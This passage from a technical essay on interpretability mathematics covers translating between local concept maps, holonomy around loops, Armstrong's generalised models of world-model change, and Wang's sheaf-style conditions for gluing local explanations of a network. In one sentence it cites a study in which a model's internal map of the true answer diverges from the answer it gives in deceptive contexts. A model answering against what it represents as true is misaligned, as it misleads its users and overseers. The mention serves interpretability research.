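Cutting the overlap between the warmth maps in two left a person with different readings on either side of a border and no way to connect them. The overlap could have provided a way, because both maps give a reading for any state in it, and a person can collect these pairs of readings into a dictionary for translating between the maps. On this view, local maps can give different readings, as Celsius and Fahrenheit thermometers do for the same temperature, or even use different concepts, as long as a person can translate between them wherever both apply.

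### When a translation exists

Let *f* and *g* be two concept maps. A transition map from *f* to *g* is a function *t* such that *t*(*f*(*s*)) = *g*(*s*) for every state *s* in the overlap. Charts are one-to-one, so for them such a function always exists. For concept maps, which send many states to one value, it exists if and only if every two states *s* and *s*′ in the overlap satisfy this condition:

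if *f*(*s*) = *f*(*s*′), then *g*(*s*) = *g*(*s*′).

If the condition fails, translation is impossible, because *t* takes only the *f*-reading as input and would need two different outputs for the same reading. Otherwise, *t* is a lookup table that pairs each *f*-reading occurring in the overlap with the *g*-reading of any overlap state that has that *f*-reading. The choice of state doesn't matter, because all such states have the same *g*-reading. The table has no entries for *f*-readings that occur only outside the overlap.

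Each map divides the overlap states into groups, where all states in a group have the same reading. Translation from *f* to *g* works if every *f*-group lies inside a single *g*-group. It works in both directions only if the two maps produce the same groups, though the groups' names may differ.

Three versions of the hot-weather map illustrate the possible cases. The cold-weather map still gives the temperature, *a*, and three of the six overlap states are enough to decide each case.

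| State (*a*, *b*) | Cold-weather map: *a* | Hot-weather map: 10 + 5*a* | Hot-weather map: (*a*, *b*) | Hot-weather map: *a* + *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 15 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 15 | (1, 1) | 2 |
| (2, 0) | 2 | 20 | (2, 0) | 2 |

If the hot-weather map gives 10 + 5*a* when the cold-weather map gives *a*, the two maps differ only in scale. A 1 on the cold-weather map always corresponds to a 15 on the hot-weather map, and a 2 to a 20, so translation works in both directions even though the maps never give the same number.

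If the hot-weather map gives both *a* and *b*, dropping *b* translates its reading into the cold-weather one. The reverse translation is impossible because the states (1, 0) and (1, 1) have different hot-weather readings but the same cold-weather reading.

The original hot-weather map, which gives *a* + *b*, can't be translated to or from the cold-weather map. The states (1, 0) and (1, 1) share a cold-weather reading of 1 but have hot-weather readings of 1 and 2. The states (1, 1) and (2, 0) share a hot-weather reading of 2 but have cold-weather readings of 1 and 2. If all six overlap states are equally common, the best guess at the hot-weather reading from the cold-weather one is right a third of the time, and the best guess in the other direction is right two-thirds of the time.

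Shrinking the overlap can make translation possible, because the condition applies to pairs of states and removing states removes pairs. For example, if the humidity is always 1, the hot-weather reading is the cold-weather reading plus 1. A researcher could split the overlap by humidity and write three dictionaries. But choosing the right one requires knowing the humidity, which the cold-weather map leaves out.

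An exact translation also carries over the rules for how the readings change. Suppose each map has passed the test of giving the same result whether the AI's dynamics are run before or after translating. As the air cools, the cold-weather reading falls by 1 each hour and the rescaled hot-weather reading falls by 5. As long as the AI stays in the overlap, translating the first rule gives the second, so nobody has to check separately that the two rules agree.

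### How much a translation proves

The existence of a transition map *t* is weak evidence when the overlap is small or the readings rarely repeat. If the overlap contains only one state, any map translates into any other. Probe scores on a real network raise the same problem because they are decimal numbers and almost never coincide. If 10,000 sampled activations have 10,000 different scores, the condition has no pairs to test, and a lookup table with 10,000 entries can translate them into any other map's readings. The test is informative only if the researcher limits *t* to simple functions, such as straight lines, and tries it on new states.

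Even a perfect translation on a large overlap doesn't show that two maps track the same thing elsewhere. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, for example, a map of the true answer translates exactly into a map of the prescribed answer in truthful contexts, but the two are opposites in deceptive contexts. Two maps will also translate perfectly if both are wrong about the same states in the same way.

Translation can also fail for more than one reason. A map that records only *a* can't be translated into one that records the pair (*a*, *b*), because the second map keeps more detail, but both may be correct. If one map records *a* and the other records *a* + *b*, each distinguishes states that the other merges. These maps may describe two different properties of the air, and they conflict only if somebody claims that both measure the same property.

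### Chains and loops of translations

Where three regions A, B and C share states, exact translations automatically satisfy the cocycle condition, which means that translating from A to B and then from B to C gives the same result as translating directly from A to C. For a state *s* in all three regions, the first route turns the A-reading of *s* into its B-reading and then its C-reading, and the direct translation gives the same C-reading. Paluzo-Hidalgo and Ike use this argument for autoencoder charts, but concept maps need no decoders once the transition maps exist.

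The argument covers only those readings that some state in all three regions has. Where there is no such state, a loop of exact translations can bring a reading back changed. Suppose that an AI tracks an arrow that points to one of the twelve hours on a clock face, and that three maps describe its direction, each with two words:

- Map A covers 12, 1 and 2, which it calls "up", and 6, 7 and 8, which it calls "down".
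- Map B covers 2, 3 and 4, which it calls "right", and 8, 9 and 10, which it calls "left".
- Map C covers 4, 5 and 6, which it calls "down", and 10, 11 and 12, which it calls "up".

All three maps are accurate for every hour they cover. A and B overlap at 2 and 8, where A's "up" translates as B's "right" and A's "down" as B's "left". B and C overlap at 4 and 10, where B's "right" translates as C's "down" and B's "left" as C's "up". C and A overlap at 6 and 12, where each word translates as itself. Translated from A to B to C and back to A, "up" becomes "right", then "down", and stays "down", while "down" comes back as "up" by the same route.

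The change that remains after translating around a closed loop is the loop's *holonomy*, which here swaps the two words. Every map and translation is correct. The step from "up" to "right" is correct for an arrow at 2, and the step from "right" to "down" is correct for an arrow at 4. Map B uses "right" for both states, so the translation can start from one and continue from the other. This could not happen if the charts were one-to-one and had no point common to all of them, because every reading from the first overlap would belong to a point outside the second, and the next translation would have no entry for it.

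Renaming the words doesn't help, because exchanging the two words of one map changes the translations on both sides of it, so the number of swaps around the loop stays odd. Paluzo-Hidalgo and Ike give the standard geometric example, the Möbius band, a strip of paper with its ends joined after a half twist. Two charts that each cover a bit more than half of the band overlap in two separate places. If their "up" directions agree in one place, they are opposite in the other, and reversing one chart only switches which place is which.

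A single state common to all three regions would rule out the swap. Its word would come back unchanged, and if the translations are two-way, so would the other word. With three words per map, one common state guarantees only that its own word comes back unchanged, and the other two could still change places. Testing a loop for disagreement is therefore most informative where the regions form a ring with no state common to all of them.

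#### Translations fitted to data

Loops can also fail because the translations are estimates. Suppose a researcher ignores the failed condition and translates between the original warmth maps anyway, using the average reading. If all six overlap states are equally common, a cold-weather 1 becomes a hot-weather 2, and a cold-weather 2 becomes a hot-weather 3. The states with a hot-weather reading of 2 have an average cold-weather reading of 1.5, and so do those with a hot-weather reading of 3. Both original readings therefore come back as 1.5, so even a loop of two maps erases the difference between them.

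In *Atlas-based Manifold Representations for Interpretable Riemannian Machine Learning*, Robinett, Madejski and colleagues (2025) learned atlases from clouds of data points, fitting each chart by a separate regression. Two neighbouring charts might therefore place their patches of surface slightly apart, with no shared points from which to work out a transition map, so the team stored the transition maps separately from the charts. For each transition, they measured the distance between where the first chart puts a point and where the second puts it after translation. This distance shrinks to zero as the numbers of charts and data points grow. With finite numbers of both, the errors can accumulate over several transitions, although the team's computations worked well in practice.

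When concept maps have discrete readings, the error rate around a loop of translations is at most the sum of the individual error rates, measured on the states that all the regions share. If each of three translations is wrong for at most 5% of these states, the loop returns the wrong reading for at most 15% of them. The bound doesn't apply when the regions form a ring with no states common to all of them. In that case, even perfect translations can swap every reading by the end of the loop.

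### The geometry of many-to-one maps

Geometers already have a theory of local maps that lose detail. A *submersion* is a smooth map that, near any point, amounts to keeping some coordinates and dropping the rest. If temperature and humidity varied continuously, both original warmth maps would be submersions. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Foliation* defines a system of submersions as compatible if, near every point of an overlap, a smooth and invertible function turns one map's readings into the other's. The sets of points with equal readings then join across the overlaps into *leaves*, and the division of the space into leaves is a *foliation*.

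The maps *a* and 10 + 5*a* are compatible, and their leaves are the lines of constant temperature. The maps *a* and *a* + *b* are not compatible near any point, because their lines of equal reading cross. Compatible maps therefore group the states in the same way, though the names of the groups can vary from region to region.

In *A Hadamard theorem in transversely affine geometry with applications to affine orbifolds*, Caramello, Puel Martins and Costa e Silva (2025) define two points as being on the same leaf if a chain of overlapping patches connects them, where each patch is a connected set of points with equal readings in one local map. A leaf can return to a region with a different reading, and sliding along it back to the starting region produces a holonomy transformation of the readings there. A function is well defined on the collection of leaves only if it is constant on each leaf.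 Caramello and colleagues call such a function *basic*.

Basic functions are the natural candidates for a concept that every local map can express. Suppose each local map on the Möbius band gives the signed distance from the centre line. One trip round the band reverses the sign, so the sign is not basic, but the unsigned distance is. The maps therefore share a concept, though it is coarser than the one each gives locally. The clock maps share no concept that distinguishes between hours. Chaining their groups together links 12, 1 and 2 to 3 and 4, then to 5 and 6, and so on round the face, so a concept that depended only on each map's reading would have the same value at every hour.

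André Haefliger introduced a more general structure in 1970 for local maps that are not submersions. *Chern-Weil theory for Haefliger-singular foliations* (2021) defines it with local maps that only have to be continuous. The maps may then no longer determine the translations. If two maps both assign 0 to every point in an overlap, then "leave it unchanged" and "double it" are both correct translations of 0, but they differ for every other number. The definition therefore has to include the translations, as the Encyclopedia of Mathematics explains in *Haefliger structure*, and the cocycle condition becomes a requirement on them. Similarly, extending a dictionary of concepts beyond the readings found in the overlap adds an assumption, and the consistency of that extension needs a separate check.

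Foliations and Haefliger structures only partly fit concept maps. Both require invertible translations, which excludes every case where one map is more detailed than its neighbour. They also use continuous coordinates, whereas many human concepts are closer to "true" and "false".

### Armstrong's generalised models

Stuart Armstrong, then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, proposed a formalism without these restrictions. It was meant to describe how an agent moves from one imperfect model of the world to another, with no perfect model to aim for. *"Generalised" models*, his slides for a talk at a summit on category theory and AI safety (recorded in Topos Institute's *Finding the Right Abstractions*, 2021), lists four requirements for the formalism. It should cover all kinds of model, do so easily, describe the transitions between them, and make those transitions understandable.

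Interest in transitions comes from the problem behind ontological crises, which is that an agent's goals still refer to its old model after its world model changes. In the podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (AXRP, 2022), Armstrong treated an increase in an AI's capabilities as partly a change in its world model. He argued that making the goals change along with the model would solve part of the alignment problem.

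A *generalised model* has three components. The first is a set of features, each with a name and a set of possible values. For example, a feature named "temperature" could have the positive numbers as its possible values. The second is a set of environments, which are the combinations of feature values that the model covers. The third is a probability distribution *Q* over the environments, which encodes the model's laws. Under the ideal gas law, for instance, pressure times volume is proportional to the amount of gas times its temperature, so a model of ideal gases gives probability zero to any combination that breaks this law.

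A category is a collection of objects with arrows between them, called *morphisms*, that one can follow one after another. Here the objects are generalised models, and a morphism is a relation *r* that links environments of one model with environments of the other. One environment may have several links, in either direction. For every set E₀ of environments in the first model and every set E₁ in the second, the relation has to satisfy

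*Q*₀(E₀) ≤ *Q*₁(*r*(E₀)) and *Q*₁(E₁) ≤ *Q*₀(*r*⁻¹(E₁)),

where *r*(E₀) is everything linked to E₀ and *r*⁻¹(E₁) is everything linked to E₁. One can picture probability flowing along the links. Whatever flows out of E₀ has to arrive somewhere in *r*(E₀), which may also receive probability from elsewhere.

This allows a connection where no transition map exists. Suppose we link a cold-weather reading to a hot-weather reading if some overlap state has both. Cold-weather 1 is then linked to hot-weather 1, 2 and 3, and cold-weather 2 to hot-weather 2, 3 and 4. If the six states are equally common, each cold-weather reading has probability 1/2, and the hot-weather readings from 1 to 4 have probabilities 1/6, 1/3, 1/3 and 1/6. The hot-weather readings linked to cold-weather 1 have a total probability of 5/6, which is more than 1/2. The other inequalities also hold, so the relation is a morphism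 even though neither reading determines the other.

#### The underlying model

Every morphism between two finite models of this kind has an *underlying model*, which combines the features of both. Its environments are pairs of linked environments, one from each model. Each pair has a probability, and summing over the pairs that contain a given environment gives that environment's probability under *Q*₀ or *Q*₁. The proof starts by assigning all the probability of each first-model environment to any one of its links. If some second-model environment then has too much, another has too little. The inequalities guarantee a chain of links along which to move the excess, and repeating this step removes every mismatch.

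In the warmth example, the underlying model recombines what the two maps separated. Each of the six overlap states has its own linked pair of readings, so the pairs amount to the AI's own variables. But the probabilities on the pairs are not unique.

| Cold-weather reading | Hot-weather reading | AI state | Actual probability | Another solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (1, 0) | 1/6 | 1/6 |
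| 1 | 2 | (1, 1) | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 3 | (1, 2) | 1/6 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | (2, 0) | 1/6 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | (2, 1) | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 4 | (2, 2) | 1/6 | 1/6 |

Both columns of probabilities give the same totals for each map. In the actual distribution, a hot-weather reading of 2 leaves the cold-weather reading as uncertain as a coin toss, but in the other solution every hot-weather reading that occurs determines the cold-weather one. So a person who knew only the two models and the links between them couldn't tell whether the maps were translatable. This ambiguity doesn't arise when the relation is a function in one direction, because each environment on that side has only one link, and all its probability must go to that link.

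#### The gas laws

Armstrong uses models of a gas as an example of such a series: the ideal gas laws, the van der Waals laws, a model of bouncing atoms, and quantum models. The ideal model's features are pressure, volume, temperature and amount. The van der Waals model also accounts for the molecules' volume and their attraction to one another, which both depend on the gas. For one mole in one litre at 0 °C, the ideal law gives a pressure of 22.7 bar for any gas, while the van der Waals equation gives about 22.3 bar for nitrogen and 20.1 bar for carbon dioxide.

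Going from the ideal model to the van der Waals model takes two steps. The first is a *refinement*, which adds the new features but keeps the old predictions. One environment, "a mole of gas in a litre at 0 °C", becomes several, one for each gas, all still at 22.7 bar. This relation is a morphism, and it is one-to-many, like the one-way case of the warmth maps. The second step is an *improvement*, which keeps the features but replaces the probabilities with better ones, putting carbon dioxide at 20.1 bar. If we ignore which gas it is, we get a combination to which the ideal law gives probability zero, so the second inequality requires a positive probability to be no greater than zero.

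According to Armstrong, most changes of model are refinements followed by improvements. The morphisms therefore describe how the vocabulary changes but not how the predictions change. The change in predictions is the harder part when an AI predicts better than the person whose concepts it has to express.

#### Which relations should count

Armstrong acknowledged this gap in the slides, noting that improvements to *Q* are not integrated into the formalism and that features are not well integrated into the category theory, and concluding that transitions between models are not so easy to understand. Armstrong had doubts about category theory as a mathematical tool and valued it mainly for forcing careful definitions.

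A category theorist who later examined the formalism thought its central definition was still unsettled. Theorems about a category depend on what its morphisms are, and there were several possible definitions with no clear reason to prefer one. The two inequalities suit models that are compatible descriptions of one world, but not an agent that changes its mind. When the agent learns that it isn't raining, for example, the rainy environments that had some probability before now have no links, which breaks the first inequality. Yet the slides include Bayesian updating among their simple examples. Armstrong introduced looser, "imperfect" morphisms for such changes, but the category theorist found none of the proposed conditions captured even a Bayesian update.

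The critic's other objection explains the two solutions in the warmth table. Each model connects its own features by probabilities, but a relation between models records only whether two environments are compatible, not how rare a compatible pair is. The suggested repair is to drop the relation and use the joint distribution over pairs as the morphism. This would distinguish the two solutions and provide a probabilistic translation where no exact one exists. With the actual probabilities, a cold-weather 1 becomes a hot-weather 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, and translating back from that reading alone returns a 1 two-thirds of the time. The repair is incomplete because recovering each model from the joint distribution requires summing over the other model's features, which may be impossible if *Q* is defined for only some sets of environments.

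## Requiring one explanation that fits every region

A translation connects two maps at a time, and the clock example showed that three correct maps with correct translations can still fail to form a consistent whole. Under a stricter test, local explanations are consistent only if a single explanation covers the entire system and matches each local one when restricted to that region. *The Quantum Rashomon Effect as a Failure of Gluing* (2025) applies the same test to accounts of quantum experiments, where partial accounts support one overall narrative only if a single account restricts to all of them.

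Requiring one explanation that fits every region is stricter than requiring neighbouring explanations to agree where they overlap. *SEAM* (2026), a method for auditing machine-learning models in science, accepts a family of local explanations if neighbours agree on every overlap. An example from *Global Coherence* (2026), which concerns teams of AI agents, shows that such agreement can exist even when no single explanation fits every region. Take three yes-or-no facts, A, B and C. One agent knows that A and B are equal, another that B and C are equal, and a third that A and C differ. Any two agents share one fact, and both consider either value of it possible, so they agree on the overlap. Yet no assignment of values satisfies all three agents. If each agent instead had to choose specific values consistent with what it knows, at least two would disagree about a fact they share. Whether the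 conflict appears on an overlap therefore depends on whether the agents compare the values they consider possible or the values they have chosen.

For explanations of machines, Wang worked out the most detailed version of this view in a draft paper from March 2026.

### The machine, the judge and the square

Wang treats an AI as a machine that works in steps. At each step it takes its current state and an input, and produces a next state and an output:

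α : S × I → S × O.

For a neural network, the state could be the activations at one layer, and a step would produce the next layer's activations and the network's output.

A person who wants to understand the machine first chooses a *judge*, a pair of functions, *j*_I and *j*_O, that translate inputs and outputs into human terms. *j*_I might label a prompt "rude" or "civil", and *j*_O might label a reply "helpful" or "unhelpful". The judge doesn't use the machine's internal states. Wang notes that one could build a judge from probes on a second model. Every region uses the same judge, so the framework assumes that people already share a vocabulary for what goes into the machine and what comes out.

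An explanation consists of a simpler machine, α′, whose inputs and outputs are the human labels, and a function ψ that translates the AI's states into states of the simpler machine. Here ψ plays the part of the local concept map. The explanation has to pass the earlier test of translating before or after a step, which Wang draws as a square:

α′(ψ(*s*), *j*_I(*i*)) = (ψ(next state), *j*_O(output)).

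The definition allows two versions of ψ, one for the state where a step begins and one for the state where it ends. Wang needs both because a region's set of starting states may differ from its set of arrival states. But the two versions can differ even for a state that appears in both sets.

The simplest explanations are *stateless*, meaning that their simple machine has only one state. They reduce to a function *g* from input labels to output labels. If the network computes *f*, the square becomes *g*(*j*_I(*i*)) = *j*_O(*f*(*i*)). Wang counts a probe that predicts a concept score from interpretable inputs as a stateless explanation. A small automaton extracted from a transformer is an explanation with several states.

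A region restricts the machine to some of its states, inputs and outputs. A finite collection of regions is a *covering* if every pair of a starting state and an input lies in at least one region, and so does every pair of an arrival state and an output. Covering the states and the inputs separately is not enough, because if one region contained only state 1 and input *a*, and the other only state 2 and input *b*, no explanation would cover what the machine does in state 1 when it receives *b*.

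Wang also requires the sets and functions to be geometrically tame, which rules out shapes with infinitely many separate pieces. Networks with the usual activation functions satisfy this requirement.

### Four notions of the same explanation

To decide whether two local explanations agree on an overlap, we need to know when two explanations count as the same. Wang studies four answers, from finest to coarsest.

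| Notion | Two explanations are the same if | Separation | Gluing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | they are identical in every detail | yes | yes |
| Structural ("cogerm") | they have in common a self-contained part that includes every state their translations use | no | yes |
| Behavioural | they give the same outputs for every sequence of input labels | yes | no |
| Restricted-interface | they give the same outputs for every sequence of the labels that occur in the region | not in general | not in general |

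Wang's *Presheaves of Explanations on Categories of Systems* (2026) gives an example that separates the structural notion from the behavioural one. The AI has one state and always gives the same output. One explanation cycles through three states and another cycles through six, and both give that output at every step. The two explanations behave identically but differ structurally, because the six-state cycle contains no smaller self-contained machine and has too many states to fit into the three-state cycle.

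Wang summarizes the pattern as finer notions allowing gluing but breaking separation, and coarser ones doing the reverse. Only the two middle rows show this trade-off, because the raw notion has both properties and the restricted-interface notion can lack both.

#### Why the raw notion is too easy to glue

Restricting a raw explanation to a smaller region discards the translations of states outside that region but leaves its simple machine unchanged. Two people therefore agree on an overlap only if they already use exactly the same simple machine, including any internal states that neither of them needs there. Gluing succeeds because they have already agreed on most of the result and only have to join their translations. Two people who had worked independently would almost never reach that agreement.

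#### What the structural notion misses

Suppose an AI has two states that never change and give the same output, and each state has its own region. One explanation merges the two states and another keeps them distinct. Within either region, both explanations describe a single unchanging state, so they have the same structure there. No region contains both states, so the explanations differ only over the AI as a whole, and separation fails.

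To prove that structural explanations glue, Wang joins the simple machines along the parts they have in common, adding one region at a time. This works for two regions but can fail for three that form a ring. The clock from the previous section is a counterexample if the arrow never moves and the output is always the same. Each of the maps A, B and C is then a two-state explanation, and each pair matches on the hours that both cover. A global explanation that restricted to all three would have to give 2 and 4 the same state because of B, 4 and 6 because of C, and 6 and 8 because of A. It would then give 2 and 8 the same state, but A keeps them apart, so no global explanation exists. This is the same obstruction that appeared earlier as a swap of two words around a loop. The "yes" in the table therefore needs an extra condition when there are more than two regions.

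#### Comparing predictions only

Wang regards the behavioural notion as the natural one for interpretability, because people care more about an explanation's predictions than its wiring. Separation holds because explanations are compared one state at a time. Every state lies in some region, so two explanations that agree in every region make the same predictions from every state. The clock also stops being a problem, because all twelve hours produce the same output forever, so a one-state explanation restricts to all three maps.

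The behavioural test compares only predictions, so it can't show which map gives the right meaning of "warm", a question that matters for concept maps. Suppose that both warmth maps correctly explain some output of the AI throughout their overlap. States with equal readings on either map must then give the same output. The cold-weather map groups the three states where *a* is 1 and the three where *a* is 2, and the hot-weather map groups (1, 1) with (2, 0). Together these groups link all six states, so the output must be the same in all of them. If the output varies, at least one of the maps doesn't explain it. If it doesn't vary, both maps predict the same output throughout the overlap, despite their different readings.

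#### Labels that never meet

The restricted-interface notion compares predictions only for labels that occur in the region. In Wang's counterexample to separation, one region contains only the input *a* and the other only *b*. Two explanations give the same outputs for every sequence of *a*s and every sequence of *b*s, but different outputs when *b* follows *a*. Even thorough testing of each region would never include that sequence. Separation holds if every region contains every label, because the restricted-interface notion is then the same as the behavioural one.

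The results depend heavily on such choices. In the slides, Wang attaches a warning to the table: "Finicky, tweaking the definitions gives different results!"

### A machine with four states

Wang shows that behavioural explanations can fail to glue with a machine that has two inputs, *a* and *b*, and four states.

| State | After input *a* | After input *b* |
|---|---|---|
| s₀ | outputs 0, stays in s₀ | outputs 0, moves to s₂ |
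| s₁ | outputs 1, stays in s₁ | outputs 1, stays in s₁ |
| s₂ | outputs 1, moves to s₁ | outputs 1, moves to s₁ |
| s₃ | outputs 1, stays in s₃ | outputs 1, moves to s₂ |

The judge gives both inputs the same label and leaves the outputs unchanged. One region contains s₀, s₁ and s₂, and the other contains s₁, s₂ and s₃, so they overlap in s₁ and s₂.

M₁, the explanation of the left-hand region, has two states, p₀ and p₁. It outputs 0 in p₀ and 1 in p₁, and always stays in the state it starts in. As starting states, s₀ translates as p₀, and s₁ and s₂ translate as p₁. The square then fixes the translations of the arrival states. From s₀ the machine can arrive in s₀ or s₂, while M₁ stays in p₀, so both s₀ and s₂ must translate as p₀ on arrival. From s₁ or s₂ the machine arrives in s₁, while M₁ stays in p₁, so s₁ must translate as p₁. With these translations, the square holds for every step in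 the region.

M₂, the explanation of the right-hand region, needs only one state, q, and always outputs 1. Every state in that region translates to q, and the square holds there too.

Wang's definition compares the predictions from each starting state in the overlap. For s₁ and s₂, both explanations predict 1 forever, so they agree.

Now suppose that some global explanation restricts to both. Let p be its translation of s₂ as an arrival state.

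1. Input *b* takes the machine from s₀ to s₂, so the global explanation moves from its translation of s₀ to p. To match M₁, it has to output 0 forever from s₀. Everything it outputs after reaching p must therefore be 0.
2. Input *b* also takes the machine from s₃ to s₂, so the global explanation moves from its translation of s₃ to the same p. To match M₂, it has to output 1 forever from s₃. Everything it outputs after reaching p must therefore be 1.

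No state can do both, so no single explanation fits every region. This happens because one state inside the overlap has arrivals from both sides, and the comparison on the overlap doesn't include them.

A simple machine that outputs 0 once and then 1 forever can still explain the whole machine. This explanation satisfies every square if s₀ as a starting state translates to the simple machine's first state and everything else translates to its later state. But its restriction to the left-hand region differs from M₁. Wang's example therefore rules out combining these two local explanations, and a researcher who got stuck this way could still look for others that do combine.

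Wang compares this pattern with neurons that respond to several unrelated concepts. Explaining such a neuron by one concept works on the data for that concept but fails on the data as a whole. The two cases share only this symptom. Those neurons arise because a network packs many concepts into one space, while the conflict in the four-state machine comes from its dynamics.

#### Would a stricter comparison have caught it?

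M₁ translates s₂ as p₁ when a step begins there and as p₀ when a step ends there. We miss the second translation if we compare only starting states. If we also compare arrival states, the two explanations disagree on the overlap, because on arrival in s₂, M₁ predicts 0 forever and M₂ predicts 1 forever. We therefore wouldn't expect them to glue.

For ordinary sets, this stricter comparison restores gluing in general. We can put the local explanations' simple machines side by side and merge any states that give the same outputs for every sequence of labels. If the local explanations agree about each shared state both at the start and on arrival, every state of the AI has one starting translation and one arrival translation in the merged machine. Every step of the AI lies inside some region, where the square holds, so the square also holds for the merged machine. The argument doesn't automatically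 apply to Wang's tame sets, because merging depends on infinitely many comparisons and the merged machine might not be tame.

Even under the stricter comparison, M₁ has a fault that doesn't depend on M₂. If the machine starts in s₀ and receives *b* and then *a*, it outputs 0 and then 1, but M₁ predicts 0 and then 0. M₁ passes the test for each step taken alone, but its translation of s₂ changes between steps, so its predictions can be wrong from the second step onwards.

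Requiring each state to have the same translation whether a step begins or ends there would rule out M₁. Since the judge doesn't distinguish *a* from *b*, s₀ and s₂ would have to translate as the same state, yet one outputs 0 and the other outputs 1. For the same reason, the left-hand region would have no explanation. It would have one if the judge distinguished the two inputs, because the machine could then serve as its own explanation.

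Requiring one translation per state can also make an explanation much more complex. Wang describes a sentiment counter that runs from 0 to 3. It goes up by one for each positive word and down by one for each negative word, but never leaves that range. A person sees "negative" for 0 and 1 and "positive" for 2 and 3. According to Wang, the lower and upper parts of the range each have a two-state explanation, but any explanation of the whole is as complex as the counter itself. With one translation per state, no explanation can merge any of the four counts, because some sequence of words separates each pair. For example, counts of 1 and 2 give the same result after any single word, but after a negative word and then a positive one, 1 returns to 1 ("negative") and 2 returns to 2 ("positive"). The two-state explanations are possible only because they treat the middle counts differently at the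 start and on arrival, as M₁ does with s₂.

### One label for two clusters of inputs

Gluing can fail even for stateless explanations, which have no arrival states to overlook. Suppose a network looks at photographs and outputs the probability that the picture shows something alive, and the judge labels each photograph with one English word. The label "bat" covers photographs of both the animal and the sports equipment. The explanation "bat gives 0.95" is correct on the animal photographs, and "bat gives 0.05" is correct on the sports photographs. No photograph belongs to both clusters, so the two explanations never conflict on an input and count as compatible, even though no single function of the label can give both numbers.

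Wang's main positive theorem identifies the judges for which this can happen. The *fibre* of a label is the set of inputs with that label. A fibre is *robustly disconnected* if it splits into parts and the split persists for nearby labels. More exactly, there are disjoint open sets V and W, each containing part of the fibre, and a neighbourhood of the label such that every input with a label in that neighbourhood lies in V or W.

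The theorem assumes that the explanations are stateless and that each covers only the labels that occur in its region. The inputs must form a compact set, which for ordinary geometric shapes means a bounded set that includes its edges. The functions must be continuous, and the possible output labels must form a connected set with at least two points, such as the numbers from 0 to 1. Under these conditions, local explanations that agree on overlaps always glue if and only if no fibre of the judge is robustly disconnected.

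#### How the proof works

Wang shows that a robustly disconnected fibre causes problems by constructing a network. The network gives one fixed output on V and on all inputs whose labels are far from the problematic one. On W, its output moves smoothly away from that value as the label approaches the problematic one. One region consists of V and the far inputs, and the other consists of W and the same far inputs. Each region has a correct explanation. The two explanations agree on the far inputs, where the regions overlap, but give different outputs at the problematic label.

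For the converse, suppose that local explanations agree on every overlap but two inputs with the same label have different outputs. Within any one region, all inputs with that label have the same output, so the output is constant on each connected part of the label's fibre. The two inputs therefore lie in separate parts, which means the fibre is disconnected. By compactness, the same split extends to the fibres of nearby labels.

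This half of the argument shows that for compact inputs every disconnected fibre is robustly disconnected, so the word "robustly" adds nothing to the theorem. It matters only for non-compact input sets, such as a rectangle with one point missing from the middle of its bottom edge. If the label is height, the missing point splits the bottom edge in two, but every horizontal line just above it is whole, so the split is not robust. Under the theorem's assumptions, the condition is that the inputs behind each label form one connected piece.

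#### What the theorem covers

The theorem is about judges, and a bad judge makes failure possible but does not guarantee it. For example, if a network gives the same output for both kinds of bat, its local explanations combine, however far apart the two clusters are.

When the inputs are texts, only a judge that gives every text its own label meets the condition. Texts are separate items with nothing between them, so any label that covers two different texts has a disconnected fibre. The condition becomes informative when the inputs are points in a continuous space, such as images or the vectors a language model converts words into. But checking whether the inputs behind a label form one piece is difficult in a space with thousands of dimensions.

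Wang adds that gluing holds trivially when the output labels are isolated values such as "yes" and "no". This is true if the inputs form one connected space, because a continuous answer then can't change from "yes" to "no". If the inputs lie in separate pieces, as the two kinds of bat photographs might, the network can answer "yes" on one piece and "no" on the other, and the original problem returns.

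There is no corresponding theorem for explanations with several states. Wang leaves that to future work, along with a fuller treatment of explanations that are only approximately correct.

#### Comparing labels instead of inputs

The two explanations of "bat" clearly conflict, but the definition doesn't count this as a disagreement because it compares explanations only on the inputs they share. Wang points out that stateless explanations do glue if each one must give an output for every label, including labels that never occur in its region. Two such explanations agree only if they are the same function, so "bat gives 0.95" and "bat gives 0.05" would disagree.

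But this requirement creates disagreements of its own. An explanation worked out from photographs of animals would need an output for "bicycle", and one worked out from photographs of vehicles would need an output for "horse". If these outputs were guesses, the explanations could disagree even though each was correct throughout its own region. We can avoid these guesses and still catch the conflict over "bat" by comparing outputs for every label that occurs in both regions, even if the regions share no inputs. If the explanations agree wherever their regions share a label, one function fits every region, although it may not be continuous.

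### The theory and the missing experiments

Wang writes that the category-theoretic framework "does not provide the proof techniques; it provides the questions". Separation follows from comparing one state at a time, the failure of gluing follows from an explicit example, and the theorem about fibres uses standard topology. Only the proof that structural explanations glue uses the more advanced parts of the framework, and Wang considers that result less relevant to interpretability. Wang argues that without the language of sheaves, nobody would have had a reason to ask whether local probes glue, or to treat separation and gluing as different problems. That is a fair defence of a first paper, but the language needs care, because the four-state machine can pass or fail depending on whether the definition of agreement includes arrival states.

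Cohomology is a set of algebraic tools for measuring how local solutions fail to combine. Wang suggests that it might eventually be used to grade such failures. A paper by Bumpus and colleagues, listed in ACT 2026's *Accepted papers and talks* (2026), uses it this way for decision problems in computer science.

How often real models produce local explanations that agree but don't glue is still unknown, and Wang lists experiments on transformers as an open question. Wang presented the work in Turin in April 2026, and the Applied Category Theory conference accepted it that year. Wang's *Curriculum Vitae* (2026) includes no sequel on explanations, and the later preprints are about evaluating AI systems and verifying AI training. The closest experimental work is *Gluing Local Contexts into Global Meaning* (2026), which builds sheaves from a transformer's internal representations, a different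 construction from Wang's.

An experiment on concept maps would also need an extension of the theory. Wang divides the machine's states, inputs and outputs into regions but keeps the judge fixed. Wang expects that dividing a network into its components, or using coarser and finer judges in different places, will require different mathematics. This problem arises for the cold-weather and hot-weather maps of warmth if they belong to two people with different vocabularies, because there is then no common judge to test a single explanation against.

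## Networks of causal models that adjust until they agree

Two AI systems with different internal variables, like two people with different vocabularies, have no common standard for judging their models. D'Acunto and Battiloro (2025), in *The Relativity of Causal Knowledge*, treat this as the normal case. They hold that every causal model is an imperfect description from a particular perspective, so asking for the one true causal model of a system is ill-posed. They don't conclude that all descriptions are equally good. On their view, shared causal knowledge is whatever the separate models agree on after translation.

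### Knowledge that passes through other models

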